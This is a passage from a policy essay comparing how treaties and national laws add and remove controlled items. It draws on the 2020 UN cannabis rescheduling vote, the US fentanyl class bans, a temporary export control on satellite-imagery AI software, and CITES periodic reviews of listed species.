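Only the first result is a fairly direct finding on whether a drug met the criteria for its schedule. The THC proposal would have moved the substance from one treaty to the other. When governments drew up the 1961 convention, scientists had not yet identified THC as the main psychoactive compound in cannabis, so it went into the 1971 convention. The committee wanted THC listed with cannabis in the 1961 convention, as morphine is listed with opium. It pointed to illicit products such as butane hash oil, some of which contain up to 90 per cent THC, and judged their potential for harm at least as great as that of cannabis.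 The committee thus applied the same test at one meeting to support both stricter and lighter control.

The move also needed more than a simple majority. According to the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs' *Report on the reconvened sixty-third session* (2020), members agreed beforehand that if they added THC to the 1961 schedule but failed to delete it from the 1971 schedule, the addition would not stand, because they wanted to avoid having a substance under both treaties. The deletion needed 36 votes, so in practice the whole move did too. It received 23, which was three short of the simple majority needed for the addition and 13 short of the number needed for the deletion.

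Under the same agreement, the proposal on THC medicines failed without a vote on its merits. The committee had found no problems of abuse or dependence with these medicines and no diversion to non-medical use, and it did not want to impede patients' access to them. Tying the decision on the medicines to the decision on THC made some sense for Marinol, which contains synthetic THC and is subject to the 1971 convention, but less for Sativex, a multiple sclerosis medicine made from cannabis, because the 1961 convention already covered it.

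The vote on extracts and tinctures was more about an awkward category than a danger. The entry covers both intoxicating hash oil and medicines that are mostly cannabidiol. The committee noted that the 1961 convention might cover all these products anyway, as preparations of cannabis or, if THC were moved to that convention, of THC. In that case, deleting the entry would have simplified the schedule and removed few products from control, but the Commission kept it.

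The cannabidiol footnote lost by the widest margin, although the committee had found that cannabidiol has no potential for abuse or dependence. The United States accepted the science but voted against the footnote. It argued that the treaties control only substances included in a schedule, so cannabidiol would stay uncontrolled without any action. It also argued that the footnote would create a class of wholly exempt preparations, which would require a treaty amendment. The 43 votes against the footnote are therefore poor evidence that governments thought cannabidiol dangerous.

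### What the two sides argued

The United States said that cannabis no longer met the criterion for Schedule IV because trials had established a medical use. Its main example was Epidiolex, a purified cannabidiol medicine that American regulators approved in 2018 for two rare childhood seizure disorders. It also said that cannabis can cause addiction and lasting harm to adolescents and pregnant women.

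The weakness in this argument is that Epidiolex shows only that cannabidiol is useful. The American delegation itself noted that the plant had not been approved as a treatment for any condition, so a sceptic could say that the medical advantage belongs to one harmless component and not to the drug in the schedule. The committee's case was stronger because it also rested on the first part of the test. If cannabis is not particularly liable to produce ill effects on the scale of heroin's, it does not belong in Schedule IV even if it has no medical use.

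Opponents stressed the harm that cannabis does. Russia called it "the most abused drug globally", according to AllSides' *U.N. Commission Removes Cannabis From Its Most Strict Drug Control List* (2020). Global Ganja Report, a site that favours legalisation, quotes Chile linking use to depression, cognitive deficits and psychotic symptoms in *UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs deschedules cannabis*. The committee largely agreed about the risks, which were one reason it wanted cannabis to stay in Schedule I. These statements do not show that cannabis is exceptionally dangerous even among controlled drugs, which opponents needed to show to defend keeping it in Schedule IV.

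Japan objected on different grounds, arguing that the change itself might harm health and society, especially among the young. If teenagers take a downgrading as official word that cannabis is safe, more of them may use it, even though the drug hasn't changed. A supporter of a single test should be willing to consider this kind of separate reason. Researchers could also examine the claim, for instance by surveying young people's beliefs before and after an announcement. Without such evidence, the same objection could be made to downgrading any drug.

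Some governments also cared about who should decide. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs (2020) respected WHO's role in reviewing substances but stressed the Commission's principal role as the UN's policy-making body on drugs. Singapore associated itself with a joint statement that Russia's ambassador read out for a group of like-minded countries. The Russian Mission in Vienna's *Joint Statement at the second intersessional meeting of the 63rd session* (2020) records a similar statement that more than 20 states had joined two months earlier.

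Singapore had a point, because science alone cannot settle how much harm justifies international control. The committee can estimate how many users become dependent, but it has no special authority on how many is too many. Governments can still make that judgement under a single test, as long as they apply the same standard when adding a drug as when removing one. A government that thinks widespread moderate harm justifies keeping cannabis in the strictest schedule should then be ready to put other drugs with similar effects there.

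Reformers only partly agreed with WHO. Transform welcomed the vote but was disappointed that cannabis stayed in the same schedule as heroin and cocaine. In *WHO's First-Ever Critical Review of Cannabis*, Walsh praised the recommendation on Schedule IV but questioned some of the committee's methods and other conclusions.

The roll calls also show that members did not vote as two fixed blocs. According to the UN's *Commission on Narcotic Drugs decisions taken at its reconvened sixty-third session* (2021), India, Jamaica and Thailand supported taking cannabis out of Schedule IV but opposed deleting extracts and tinctures, while Chile did the reverse. The United States, Canada and Mexico voted for the cannabis change and against moving THC. Hungary voted against the other European Union members on cannabis but with them on THC.

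### What changed when cannabis left Schedule IV

Removing cannabis from Schedule IV ended two treaty duties, though parties can still ban the drug. While cannabis was in the schedule, each party had to adopt any special measures it thought necessary because of the drug's particularly dangerous properties. A party also had to ban the drug, except for research, if it judged a ban the best way to protect public health in its own conditions. Both duties depended on the party's own judgment, so even before the vote, a party that saw no need for a ban did not have to impose one.

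The rules of Schedule I still apply, including the duty to limit cannabis to medical and scientific purposes, so the vote gave no legal justification to countries that allow recreational sales. In *Cannabis re-classification confirmed in knife-edge vote*, Global Initiative, which studies organised crime, called the reform technical and incremental but politically significant, and expected no change in illicit markets.

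The change was most likely to have a practical effect on research. The American delegation hoped it would attract scientists whom the Schedule IV label had put off, which is plausible. The vote removed an international argument for strict national rules, but researchers working under those rules would still need the same permits until their governments changed the law.

### How the majority can change the answer

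The cannabis proposal passed by 27 votes to 25. With 52 of the 53 members voting for or against, it needed at least 27 votes. If one supporter had abstained, it would still have passed by 26 to 25. If one supporter had voted against it, the vote would have tied 26–26, and cannabis would have stayed in Schedule IV.

If cannabis had been under the 1971 convention, the same proposal, with the same evidence and the same WHO recommendation, would have fallen nine votes short of the required 36. Under the CITES rule of two-thirds of those voting, it would have needed 35 votes and fallen eight short. Under the Rotterdam Convention, one objection would have stopped it.

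Both drug conventions require the same majority to add a substance as to remove it, but a two-thirds rule favours whatever status the substance already has. Suppose 30 of the Commission's 53 members think a drug should be controlled and 23 think it should not. If the drug is not yet listed, a proposal to add it gets 30 votes, short of the 36 required, and the drug stays uncontrolled. If it is already listed, a proposal to remove it gets 23 votes, and the drug stays controlled. The evidence and the members' views of it are the same in both cases, so the drug's legal status depends on whether it was already listed.

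A simple majority avoids this. With the same 30 members in favour of control, a proposal to add the drug would pass and a proposal to delete it would fail, so the drug would end up under control either way. But decisions would be less stable, because a drug could move back and forth as a few governments changed their minds or lost their seats. Governments can require a higher majority for more stability, but then the same test may not give the same answer in both directions.

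### When the list supplies its own standard

The 1961 listing test is also difficult to apply to removals, because it compares a substance with the drugs already in Schedule I or II. That comparison works for a new drug but is circular for one already in Schedule I, since every drug is similar to itself. A fair test for removal has to leave the drug under review out of the comparison.

The WHO committee concluded that THC met the criteria for Schedule I because it resembled cannabis, which was already there. But the committee had also judged cannabis less risky than most other Schedule I drugs. If cannabis is in too strict a schedule, a drug scheduled by comparison with it will be too, and each new listing becomes another standard for judging later drugs. To correct the first error, WHO would have to review every drug it had judged by comparison with cannabis.

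The committee recommended listing the six chemical relatives of THC with it, despite finding very little or no evidence that they intoxicate people, no evidence that anyone abused them and no medical use. Its reason was that standard laboratory methods have great difficulty telling them apart from THC. That is a sensible reason for control, and CITES accepts a similar one for species that look alike, but the 1961 listing test does not mention it. The test does include convertibility, so using the same test for listing and removal would not by itself free a mild substance that chemists can turn into a dangerous one, as they can turn coca leaf into cocaine.

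The usefulness of a single test therefore depends on which reasons for control it lists. If officials need to control lookalikes, the test should state that reason, so that a better laboratory method for telling them apart would become grounds for removal. If the test omits the reason, nobody knows what evidence would justify removing them.

### Article 9 of the Rotterdam Convention

The Rotterdam Convention comes closest to requiring the same test for listing and removal. Under Article 9, according to the convention's Secretariat, a party can submit information that was not available when the parties listed a chemical. If the information indicates that the chemical may no longer meet the listing criteria, the Secretariat forwards it to the Chemical Review Committee, which applies those same criteria. If the committee recommends removal, it also drafts a revision of the guidance document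 that governments use to decide on imports. The Conference of the Parties makes the final decision.

Starting a removal is easier than starting a listing in one respect, because a single party can do it. Before the committee considers a banned or severely restricted chemical for listing, countries in at least two regions must have notified the Secretariat of their own bans or restrictions.

The requirement for new information, by contrast, can protect a listing that was wrong from the start. In the case of cannabis, the trials behind Epidiolex would have counted as new information under a rule like Article 9. The stronger reason for taking cannabis out of Schedule IV was the finding that it does not kill people as heroin does, but that might not have counted, since doctors could have reported it in 1961. A strict supporter of the single test would therefore drop the requirement, or apply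 it only to chemicals whose listing had already had a full review.

There is little sign that Article 9 has ever freed a chemical from control. The Rotterdam Convention's *Information archive of the chemicals recommended for listing in Annex III*, whose entries run to 2019, shows one removal. In 2015 the parties deleted an entry for strong liquid formulations of methamidophos, a pesticide. The same decision listed methamidophos itself, which extended control to weaker formulations.

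The earlier deletions of monocrotophos and parathion entries appear to have been mergers of the same kind. The deleted entries covered particular formulations, and both pesticides are now in Annex III as whole substances. Counting these three deletions as relaxations would give the wrong impression of how Article 9 works.

The chemicals in Annex III may all still meet the criteria, so the lack of removals does not prove that the test is too strict. Governments also have less reason to seek removal than they would under a drug treaty, because a country that wants to import a listed chemical can consent to the import. An exporting country that wanted a chemical off the list would have to find new evidence, persuade the committee and then win over every other party, including those that had banned the chemical at home. Even if it succeeded, those countries could keep their bans.

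## The view that controls should expire unless renewed

Supporters of default expiry think the governments that favour a control should have to win a vote to keep it, rather than its opponents having to win one to remove it. Their argument is strongest for new items. When governments first control a new drug or technology, they know little about how people will use it, how much harm it will do or how much of that harm the control will prevent. They may still be right to act, because waiting could be dangerous. But a guess that justifies a control for two years doesn't justify it for forty, and when controls continue by default, those who favour them have little reason to check the guess. An end date gives them a reason. It also leaves the checking to those who often have the best evidence, since police laboratories and licensing offices hold records that a researcher or exporter seeking removal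 cannot see.

American drug law already requires less evidence for a temporary control than for a permanent one. To list a substance permanently, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) must consider eight factors, including the substance's pharmacology and how likely it is to cause dependence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *An Expiration Date for Temporary Control of Fentanyl Analogues* (2024), the DEA needs to consider only three for an emergency listing: the history and current pattern of abuse, the extent of that abuse, and the risk to public health. The emergency listing lasts two years, and the DEA can extend it by a year only if it has already begun the permanent procedure.

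### What research on sunset clauses supports

Legislatures have long passed laws with end dates. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, defines temporary laws as statutes with a clause that ends legal authority on a set future date, and notes that they make up a significant part of the US Congress's business.

In *Lasting Legislation*, Kysar (2011) argues that end dates don't tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Part of her case is that shifting budget baselines and exceptions to budget rules defeat the restraint that end dates are supposed to impose on public spending. That part matters little for a list of drugs or technologies, but her doubt about information still applies, because an end date creates an occasion to use evidence but someone still has to collect it.

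Lawmakers may also renew a measure for reasons that have little to do with how well it worked. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* models the process and concludes that renewal depends on which permanent policy would apply if the temporary one lapsed, and on whether key legislators can accept that policy. Suppose a temporary drug ban has achieved little. Legislators can let it lapse if older laws cover most of the same conduct, but they may renew it if those laws are weak, because they are comparing the ban with those laws and not with its original aims.

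Evidence from American states suggests that the design of an expiry clause matters. *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, Quandt's summary of a statistical study he wrote with Jones, reports the most consistent gains from laws that put an end date on whole agencies, though the gains vary considerably between states. End dates on individual rules can also help, but they are symbolic unless legislators really examine the rule and it lapses unless they act. A study published by the Mercatus Center finds that state legislatures use sunset reviews mainly as a bargaining tool to influence agencies. Governments at a treaty conference could similarly trade their renewal votes for concessions unrelated to the listed item.

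### Who has to win the vote

Under the 1971 drug convention, removing a drug from control takes two-thirds of the Commission's 53 members, or 36 votes, so 18 members can keep it listed. If listings expired and renewal also needed 36 votes, 18 members could instead end a listing by refusing to renew it. When 18 to 35 members support control, neither side has 36 votes, so the drug stays listed under the current rule but would lose its listing under the expiry rule.

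The table uses the 2020 vote to remove cannabis from Schedule IV, which passed 27 to 25 with one abstention, as a test case. It assumes that the 25 members who opposed removal would have voted to renew the listing and the 27 who supported removal would have voted against renewal.

| Voting rule | Listing persists, members vote on removal | Listing expires, members vote on renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority of those voting (1961 convention) | 27 votes, 27 needed: cannabis leaves | 25 votes, 27 needed: cannabis leaves |
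| Two-thirds of those voting (CITES) | 27 votes, 35 needed: cannabis stays | 25 votes, 35 needed: cannabis leaves |
| Two-thirds of all members (1971 convention) | 27 votes, 36 needed: cannabis stays | 25 votes, 36 needed: cannabis leaves |
| Consensus (Rotterdam Convention) | Opponents of removal object: cannabis stays | Opponents of renewal object: cannabis leaves |

With a simple majority, the default would matter only in a tie, which would end an expiring listing but not a persistent one. The default matters much more when a higher majority is required. Under consensus, expiry by default would let a single government end any control by blocking its renewal. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran used this effect to make sanctions relief easy to reverse, since one veto in the UN Security Council could end the relief.

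Someone who favours expiry because it tests the evidence should be wary of requiring a two-thirds vote for renewal, because a minority could then end a drug's listing even if the evidence supported keeping it. A treaty could instead require two-thirds to add an item and a simple majority to renew it.

### The temporary control on satellite-imagery software

The United States has applied default expiry to a piece of AI software. In 2012 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, created a temporary category, the 0Y521 series, for items that had no entry on the control list but offered a significant military or intelligence advantage or raised foreign policy concerns. While an item is in the series, BIS officials seek agreement on a control with other countries, find a longer-term American control or decide the item doesn't need one.

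In January 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security added software for training a neural network to recognise objects in satellite images and similar data to its export controls. The entry covered only software that let a user mark examples of an object such as a vehicle or house, adjusted those examples for scale, colour and rotation, trained the network on them and used it to find the object in new images. Exporters needed a licence for every destination except Canada (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2020).

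According to the *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a listing lasts one year. BIS may extend it twice, by a year each time, if the government has proposed a control to the relevant international group, in this case the Wassenaar Arrangement. To extend it further, the Under Secretary for Industry and Security must determine that doing so serves national security or foreign policy. BIS must publish every extension.

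BIS extended the software control in January 2021 because the pandemic had kept Wassenaar from formally meeting in 2020. It extended the control again in January 2022 because Wassenaar's limited discussions in 2021 had not left enough time for the proposal. Neither reason concerned how dangerous the software was. Export Compliance Daily (2022) reported at the second renewal that BIS was preparing to make the control permanent.

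The control on the software seems to have lapsed instead. As of June 2026, the table in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* still gave 6 January 2023 as the date the software would move to EAR99, the category for items the control list does not name, most of which need no licence. The table's amendment history ends in January 2022, and BIS does not appear to have announced either a further extension or a lapse. The table still lists the software, but this doesn't show that the control is in force, because it also lists an epoxy system with an end date in 2016.

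If the control did lapse, exporters no longer need the special licence. But nobody has published a finding that the software became harmless or widely available, or that the control did no good, so the listing would have ended without anyone learning whether the original guess was right.

The series worked better when another group of governments considered the proposal. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had listed certain biosensor systems, and the United States asked the Australia Group, in which governments coordinate export controls against chemical and biological weapons, to control them too. According to BIS, the group declined, the United States did not pursue the matter, and the listing expired in March 2014. In 2016 BIS listed lithium targets used to make tritium, a material for nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates nuclear export controls, agreed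 to control them in June 2017, and BIS's *Reclassification of Targets for the Production of Tritium* (2018) gave them a lasting entry. In both cases the United States faced a harder test than justifying the control to itself, because it had to persuade governments that had their own reasons to accept or refuse it.

### The temporary ban on fentanyl-related substances

In February 2018 the DEA put a class of chemicals related to fentanyl, a powerful synthetic opioid, in Schedule I of the US Controlled Substances Act for two years. American schedules are separate from the UN conventions' schedules, but Schedule I is again the strictest. The DEA defined the class by chemical structure, so it included thousands of substances, many with unknown effects. Prosecutors could already treat some of them as analogues of listed drugs, but they found such cases slow, and each jury had to evaluate the chemistry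 afresh.

The order could not last without new evidence or a new law. In January 2020, testimony from the US health department suggested that officials could not feasibly make the individual findings that permanent listing required for so many substances. Congress then extended the ban by law on the day the two years ended. The Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)* (2025) counts ten extensions by Congress, the last to September 2025. Seven came in 2021 and 2022, according to Filter's *Why Would the Temporary Class-Wide Fentanyl Bans Ever Expire?*, a critical account of the ban. One proposed extension was too short for anyone to learn much about thousands of chemicals. At a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives (2021), the chair noted that a budget bill introduced that morning would move the deadline from the end of January to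 18 February.

In July 2025 President Trump signed the HALT Fentanyl Act, which made the ban on the class permanent.

Congress asked for evidence once, when its first extension of the ban required a study from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO's *Synthetic Opioids* found that police and border officers were encountering fewer fentanyl analogues that were not individually listed, but GAO did not determine why. Law enforcement officials thought the ban had reduced the incentive to make new versions. GAO also found that the DEA had approved all 28 researchers who applied to study the substances, although researchers complained about how long approval for Schedule I work took.

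Prosecutors seldom used the class order. The Congressional Research Service reports that two people were sentenced for trafficking in substances covered by the order in fiscal year 2019 and one in 2020, compared with 895 and 1,023 for fentanyl itself. The low numbers could mean that the ban deterred chemists from making the substances or that it was unnecessary. Later figures might have helped settle this, but federal sentencing data do not generally separate substances covered only by the class order from those listed individually. In June 2025, after more than seven years of temporary control, the Congressional Research Service was still suggesting that Congress consider requiring agencies to record the difference.

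The R Street Institute (2021), a think tank that opposed a permanent ban, argued that the order had failed to reduce deaths from synthetic opioids or trafficking in the related substances. The deaths are weak evidence against the order, because most fentanyl trafficking cases involve fentanyl itself, which was under separate controls throughout. But default expiry is meant to put the burden of proof on those who want renewal, and they also lacked good evidence that the order worked.

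The deadlines may have prompted some useful work. Nine days before the ban was due to expire in May 2021, the Drug Enforcement Administration (2021) permanently listed ten of the substances by name. In December 2024, one day before another expiry date, the Drug Enforcement Administration (2024) published an order keeping seven more under individual temporary control. The timing doesn't prove that the deadlines caused these decisions, and 17 substances are a tiny share of the class. Still, an end date ought to encourage individual listing, because it replaces a guess about a whole class with findings about particular drugs.

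Congress could also have made removal easier when it made the controls permanent. In 2021 the Biden administration proposed a permanent ban with a faster procedure for moving substances that later proved less dangerous. The HALT Fentanyl Act has no such procedure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025). The DEA can still remove a harmless substance, but only through the ordinary process that officials had found unworkable for the class as a whole. After ten renewals, controls that would once have expired by default now stay in place unless someone removes them. They cover thousands of substances, and little is known about most of them.

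The theory in *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* fits this history well. At each deadline, legislators had to compare the ban with a return to the analogue cases that prosecutors disliked. They could prefer the ban without knowing whether it had reduced trafficking.

### When the exemptions expire

The Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants, a treaty on toxic chemicals that break down slowly, sets end dates for exemptions. A listed chemical stays listed, but a party can register for a "specific exemption" that lets it continue a particular use. The exemption ends five years after the treaty's controls on that chemical take effect, or on an earlier date chosen by the party. The Conference of the Parties can extend it by up to five more years, but without an extension the control becomes stricter.

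A party that wants to extend an exemption must justify its need in a report at least 12 months before the last conference that precedes the expiry date. The Stockholm Convention's *Revised review process for entries in the Register of Specific Exemptions* then gives other parties and observers about five months to submit information. The Secretariat reviews the evidence, including whether alternatives exist and what they cost, and circulates its own report three months before the conference decides. The government requesting the extension is well placed to supply evidence because it can ask its own industry what it has tried and why it cannot yet switch.

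Parties have hardly used the procedure. The Stockholm Convention's *Requests for extension of an exemption in the Register* records requests from only one party, the Republic of Korea, for two groups of fluorinated chemicals (PFOA and PFOS). Other parties may have found substitutes in time, but the lack of requests doesn't prove this, because parties can get relief in other ways. For example, South Africa's Department of Forestry, Fisheries and the Environment reports that the conference reopened its listing of UV-328, an additive that protects plastics from sunlight, to create a new exemption for sealant tape and adhesives in aircraft.

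The treaty also bars new registrations for a particular type of exemption once no party is registered for it. For one exemption, which concerns articles that contain certain flame retardants, the parties combined regular reviews with a final end date of 2030, according to the treaty text published by Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's official gazette. A manufacturer has a reason to look for a substitute if it expects an exemption to end, but a reason to wait if it expects the control itself to end.

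### Routine renewal, deadlock and waiting

The fentanyl extensions are good evidence for the objection that governments renew controls out of habit. Supporters of expiry can reply that Congress never had to justify a renewal, and that a treaty should allow renewal only after an independent body has published an assessment. The assessment would have to answer specific questions, such as how often officials used the control, what burdens it placed on lawful users and what would probably happen without it. GAO's study shows why a general duty to report isn't enough. GAO carefully described the options and competing concerns but could not determine whether the ban had caused the fall in encounters, and Congress kept extending the ban without an answer.

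Such a condition may be easier to enforce in a treaty than in national law. Congress can pass a new law that ignores the conditions in an old one, but a treaty conference cannot ignore the treaty by an ordinary vote. This protection applies only if the condition is in the treaty itself. Annex 4 of CITES Resolution Conf. 9.24, by contrast, is part of a resolution, which the conference can change. Someone would still have to fund the assessment and protect it from governments that want a particular answer.

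Publication would not prevent the opposite failure, in which a useful control lapses because governments are deadlocked or cannot meet. If the imagery software control had needed Wassenaar's approval to continue in January 2021, it would have ended because of the pandemic. BIS could extend it alone, but a treaty conference that meets every three years lacks that flexibility. One remedy is to extend a control automatically to the next meeting if the conference is cancelled or the assessment is late. Drafters would have to allow only one such extension, because repeated extensions would keep the control in place by default.

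Governments may also keep controls in force after the law behind them expires. The Export Administration Act, the legal basis for American export controls, expired in August 2001. Three days earlier, the president had ordered that the regulations stay in force under emergency powers, and they were still running on that basis in April 2018. The deadline therefore no longer showed whether Congress supported the controls.

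Firms may wait for a control to expire. If a licence takes six months and the control ends in four, an exporter has little reason to apply. A company might also delay spending on security that it would need only while the control lasted. This objection to expiry is weakest where renewal is routine, because nobody gains by waiting for a date that governments always postpone. It becomes serious if expiry works as its supporters intend and controls end when the evidence for them is poor.

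A treaty could reduce what exporters gain by waiting if it moved an item to a lighter level of control when its listing expired. After the end date, an item that had needed a licence might need only a record of each sale. Governments would still learn who was buying the item, and they would need that information if they later had to decide whether to restore the licence requirement.

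## The view that lists should be reviewed on a fixed schedule

After governments put cannabis in the strictest schedule of the 1961 convention, WHO's Expert Committee did not formally review it for more than half a century, and no rule required it to. If the convention had required a review every ten years, the committee would have examined cannabis about five times before 2018, and governments would have received its findings each time.

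People who favour fixed reviews argue that many obsolete listings survive because nobody entitled to propose a change has enough reason to do so. Under all five treaties, a patient or researcher burdened by a listing cannot propose its removal. A scheduled review puts the listing on the agenda anyway. It also avoids the main danger of an end date, because the control stays in force if governments are deadlocked or can't meet, as happened to the Wassenaar states in 2020.

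Reviews can also lead to stricter control, so people who worry about early removal have a reason to support them. After CITES reviewed two Asian turtle listings, the parties moved three turtle species up to Appendix I in 2019.

But the listing continues even if the review is late or never takes place, so a government that wants to keep the listing loses nothing in either case. CITES has run scheduled reviews for about two decades, and its records show how often they end without a decision.

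### How the CITES Periodic Review works

The steps below come from CITES's *Resolution Conf. 14.8 (Rev. CoP16)*, the 2013 version of the rules, which the parties have since revised.

First, the Animals Committee and the Plants Committee, the treaty's two scientific bodies, choose which species to review. They consider each species' Red List category and whether wild specimens have been legally traded in the past ten years. The guidelines advise them to leave out species whose situation has clearly not changed, species they reviewed in the past ten years, species already under another CITES review, and species that were the subject of a proposal at any of the previous three conferences. That last exclusion covers about nine years, so the species that governments argue about most, such as elephants and rhinos, seldom qualify.

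The Secretariat then sends the list to all parties, and the range states have 60 days to comment and to volunteer for the work. If nobody volunteers within two intervals between conferences (about six years), the committee drops the species from the review. The treaty does not pay volunteers. The resolution encourages the committees to look for outside money and to work with graduate students, including those on a CITES master's programme in Andalusia.

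The volunteer writes a report in the form of a listing proposal and assesses the species against the CITES criteria. The committee decides whether to recommend keeping the species where it is, moving it or deleting it. Under the 2013 rules, a recommended change had to go to the conference. The committee prepared a proposal and asked a range state to submit it. If none was willing, Switzerland, as the treaty's depositary government, had to submit it. The proposal needed the usual two-thirds of the votes.

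The committees grew frustrated with this process and asked the 2016 conference to change it. Under CITES's *Revision of Resolution Conf. 14.8 (Rev. CoP16) on Periodic Review of Species* (2016), they would still report every result, but they could take no further action if no range state wanted to propose a recommended change. They reasoned that their role was to give scientific advice and that a review could help range states even if the listing stayed the same. That is a fair description of their role, but the change would remove the one step that obliged the parties to decide.

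### What happened to 133 animals

CITES's *Overview of Species Under Review* (2024) records the outcome for each animal that the Animals Committee selected in four review periods, some of which overlap. The table adds up the overview's summaries. The "Dropped" count includes five animals that the Secretariat had proposed dropping but the committee had not yet decided on.

| Review period | Selected | Completed | Stopped | Dropped | Ongoing |
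|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–2010 | 71 | 30 | 10 | 31 | 0 |
| 2010–2016 | 41 | 19 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| 2013–2019 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2016–2022 | 18 | 11 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 133 | 62 | 16 | 44 | 11 |

The committee completed fewer than half of the reviews. Of the 44 animals dropped from review, 42 had no volunteer and two had no funding. In the last period, the committee chose fewer animals and completed a larger share of the reviews, but the number completed fell to 11, from 30 in the first period.

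Over 18 years, the committee selected only about one in 50 of the more than 6,000 animal species that CITES covers. The Periodic Review therefore samples the list on a schedule. CITES has never attempted to re-examine every listing at fixed intervals.

Half of the completed reviews, 31 of 62, led to a proposal to delete the animal or move it to a lighter level. Two led to proposals for stricter control, and the other 29 left the animal at its existing level. The committees count a review that confirms a listing as a success, which is reasonable because a government that defends the listing later can cite a recent assessment. The results also suggest that reviewers were not simply approving existing listings. The same share cannot be assumed for all listings, however, because countries volunteer for species they know about and may be more willing to do the work if they expect a change.

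The parties adopted 26 of the 31 proposals and rejected four. The overview does not give the outcome of the other proposal, which concerned the Puerto Rican boa. Ten of the adopted proposals deleted extinct animals, including the thylacine. Another deleted the imperial pheasant, which ornithologists now regard as a hybrid, not a species. The remaining 15 moved animals from Appendix I to Appendix II.

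None of these 26 decisions freed a living animal species from CITES control altogether. In 2013 the parties rejected two proposals that would have done so, for the grey junglefowl and the blood pheasant. The reviews have removed extinct animals from the lists and reduced the controls on some living ones, which is less than supporters of fixed reviews usually promise.

Plants have done better. In 2007 the parties deleted 24 species of cactus in two genera, 17 on a proposal from Argentina and seven on one from Mexico. CITES classes the reviews of 16 of these species as "stopped", apparently because Argentina's proposal settled the matter before anyone had finished them, so a stopped review is not always a failure.

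Several of the stopped animal reviews look like failures. In five cases the Animals Committee had recommended deletion or a move to Appendix II in 2012, but CITES records no resulting proposal. Four of the animals were extinct. The fifth was the long-tailed dunnart, a small Australian marsupial that the Red List classed as of least concern. The committee had also selected the fin whale for review, but in 2007 the parties ruled out reviewing any great whale while the International Whaling Commission's moratorium on commercial whaling was in place.

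### Who does the work

A review depends heavily on whether a capable government wants to do it. Of the 15 animals that moved to Appendix II, eight came from Australia or its territories. For the others, CITES names the United States, Canada, Mexico or Denmark (acting for the European Union). These governments all have well-funded wildlife agencies or, in Mexico's case, long experience with the procedure.

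Bhutan volunteered to review a grey langur (a monkey) and the Bengal monitor (a large lizard). Both were in Appendix I and in the Red List's lowest risk category. The committee dropped both reviews because there was no money.

Wild cats are a larger example. The committee set out to review the cat family after the 2004 conference, and in 2011 CITES invited parties to finish the outstanding work. When no party responded, the committee dropped 23 cats from the review at once. One was the ocelot, an Appendix I species that lives from the United States to Argentina. The puma was in the same group of reviews, and the Red List classed both cats as being of least concern. The United States and Canada reviewed the puma, and in 2016 the parties approved a move from Appendix I to Appendix II. The ocelot may well belong in Appendix I, since traders once killed ocelots in large numbers for their fur,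 but nobody reviewed its listing under the Periodic Review.

Proposals also seem more likely to pass when the volunteer is a country where the animal lives. CITES names such a country, or a government acting for one, for each of the 15 successful moves to Appendix II. The four rejected proposals all concerned Asian birds, and CITES names New Zealand, where none of them lives in the wild, as the party involved. Four birds at a single conference are a small sample, and the proposals may have failed for other reasons. But governments are likely to hesitate to relax protection for a species when the countries where it lives have not asked them to.

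A range state that hopes to export an animal has an interest in finding that the animal no longer needs strict protection. The committee's scrutiny of the report is the main safeguard. A reviewer without a stake in the trade would be more independent but, judging by the case of the Asian birds, may find it harder to win votes.

### From selection to decision

The Animals Committee selected 18 animals for review in July 2017, and the time from selection to decision varied widely even though the same rules applied to all. Australia reviewed four rodents and two birds, and the parties moved all six to Appendix II in 2019, two years after selection. One of the six, the central rock-rat, was critically endangered, but Annex 4 permits such a move if, among other things, there is no international demand for the animal, because trade controls do little for a species threatened by something other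 than trade.

The process took five years for three more animals. Mexico reviewed the Mexican prairie dog, and the United States reviewed the Aleutian cackling goose and the short-tailed albatross. The committee supported all three reports in 2021, and the 2022 conference moved the animals to Appendix II by consensus.

Reviewing the Guadalupe fur seal and moving it to Appendix II took eight years. The United States and Mexico volunteered for the review in 2017. Mexico submitted the report about seven years later, for the committee's July 2024 meeting, and the parties approved the move in Samarkand at the end of 2025. The 2013 rules limit how long the committee can wait for a volunteer, but they set no deadline for the volunteer to finish.

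Brazil, for example, volunteered to review two monkeys and a parrot from the 2011 selection, all listed in Appendix I and all classed as least concern on the Red List. Thirteen years later, CITES still recorded the three reviews as ongoing.

The process has been slow even for extinct animals, which ought to be the easiest cases. The committee selected the Caribbean monk seal for review in 2011, and a 2014 review recommended deleting it. The committee postponed its decision until the parties had agreed on how to treat extinct species in general, which they did in 2016. Mexico submitted a new review in 2024, and the parties deleted the seal in 2025, 14 years after its selection. The Atitlán grebe, an extinct bird from Guatemala, has taken even longer. The committee recommended deleting it in 2012, but the review stopped. The committee selected it again in 2017, but nobody volunteered to review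 it. In 2024 the grebe was still in Appendix I, and the Secretariat was proposing to drop it from the review for lack of a volunteer.

Keeping an extinct bird on a list harms almost nobody, so governments can reasonably put off removing it. The same delay matters more when the listing restricts a useful medicine or technology. An eight-year review would be especially unhelpful for an item that changes every year, because the report would describe a version that people had stopped using.

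### How a small budget stopped the whole cycle

A new round of reviews should have started after the 2022 conference. The Secretariat first had to screen the appendices for species that might be in the wrong place, but it had no money to do so. When the two committees met in June 2023, they could not choose any species or set a new schedule. The Secretariat had found the money by 2024, and preparations for the new cycle began at least a year late.

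The sum was probably small. When the committees proposed their changes in 2016, they said the new procedure would add no costs. The Secretariat disagreed, and said in CITES's 2016 paper that it had no core funding for the screening or record-keeping. It estimated the cost at 50,000 to 75,000 dollars for the three years to the next conference. A treaty with more than 180 members could easily afford that, so the lack of funding suggests that few governments thought the reviews important.

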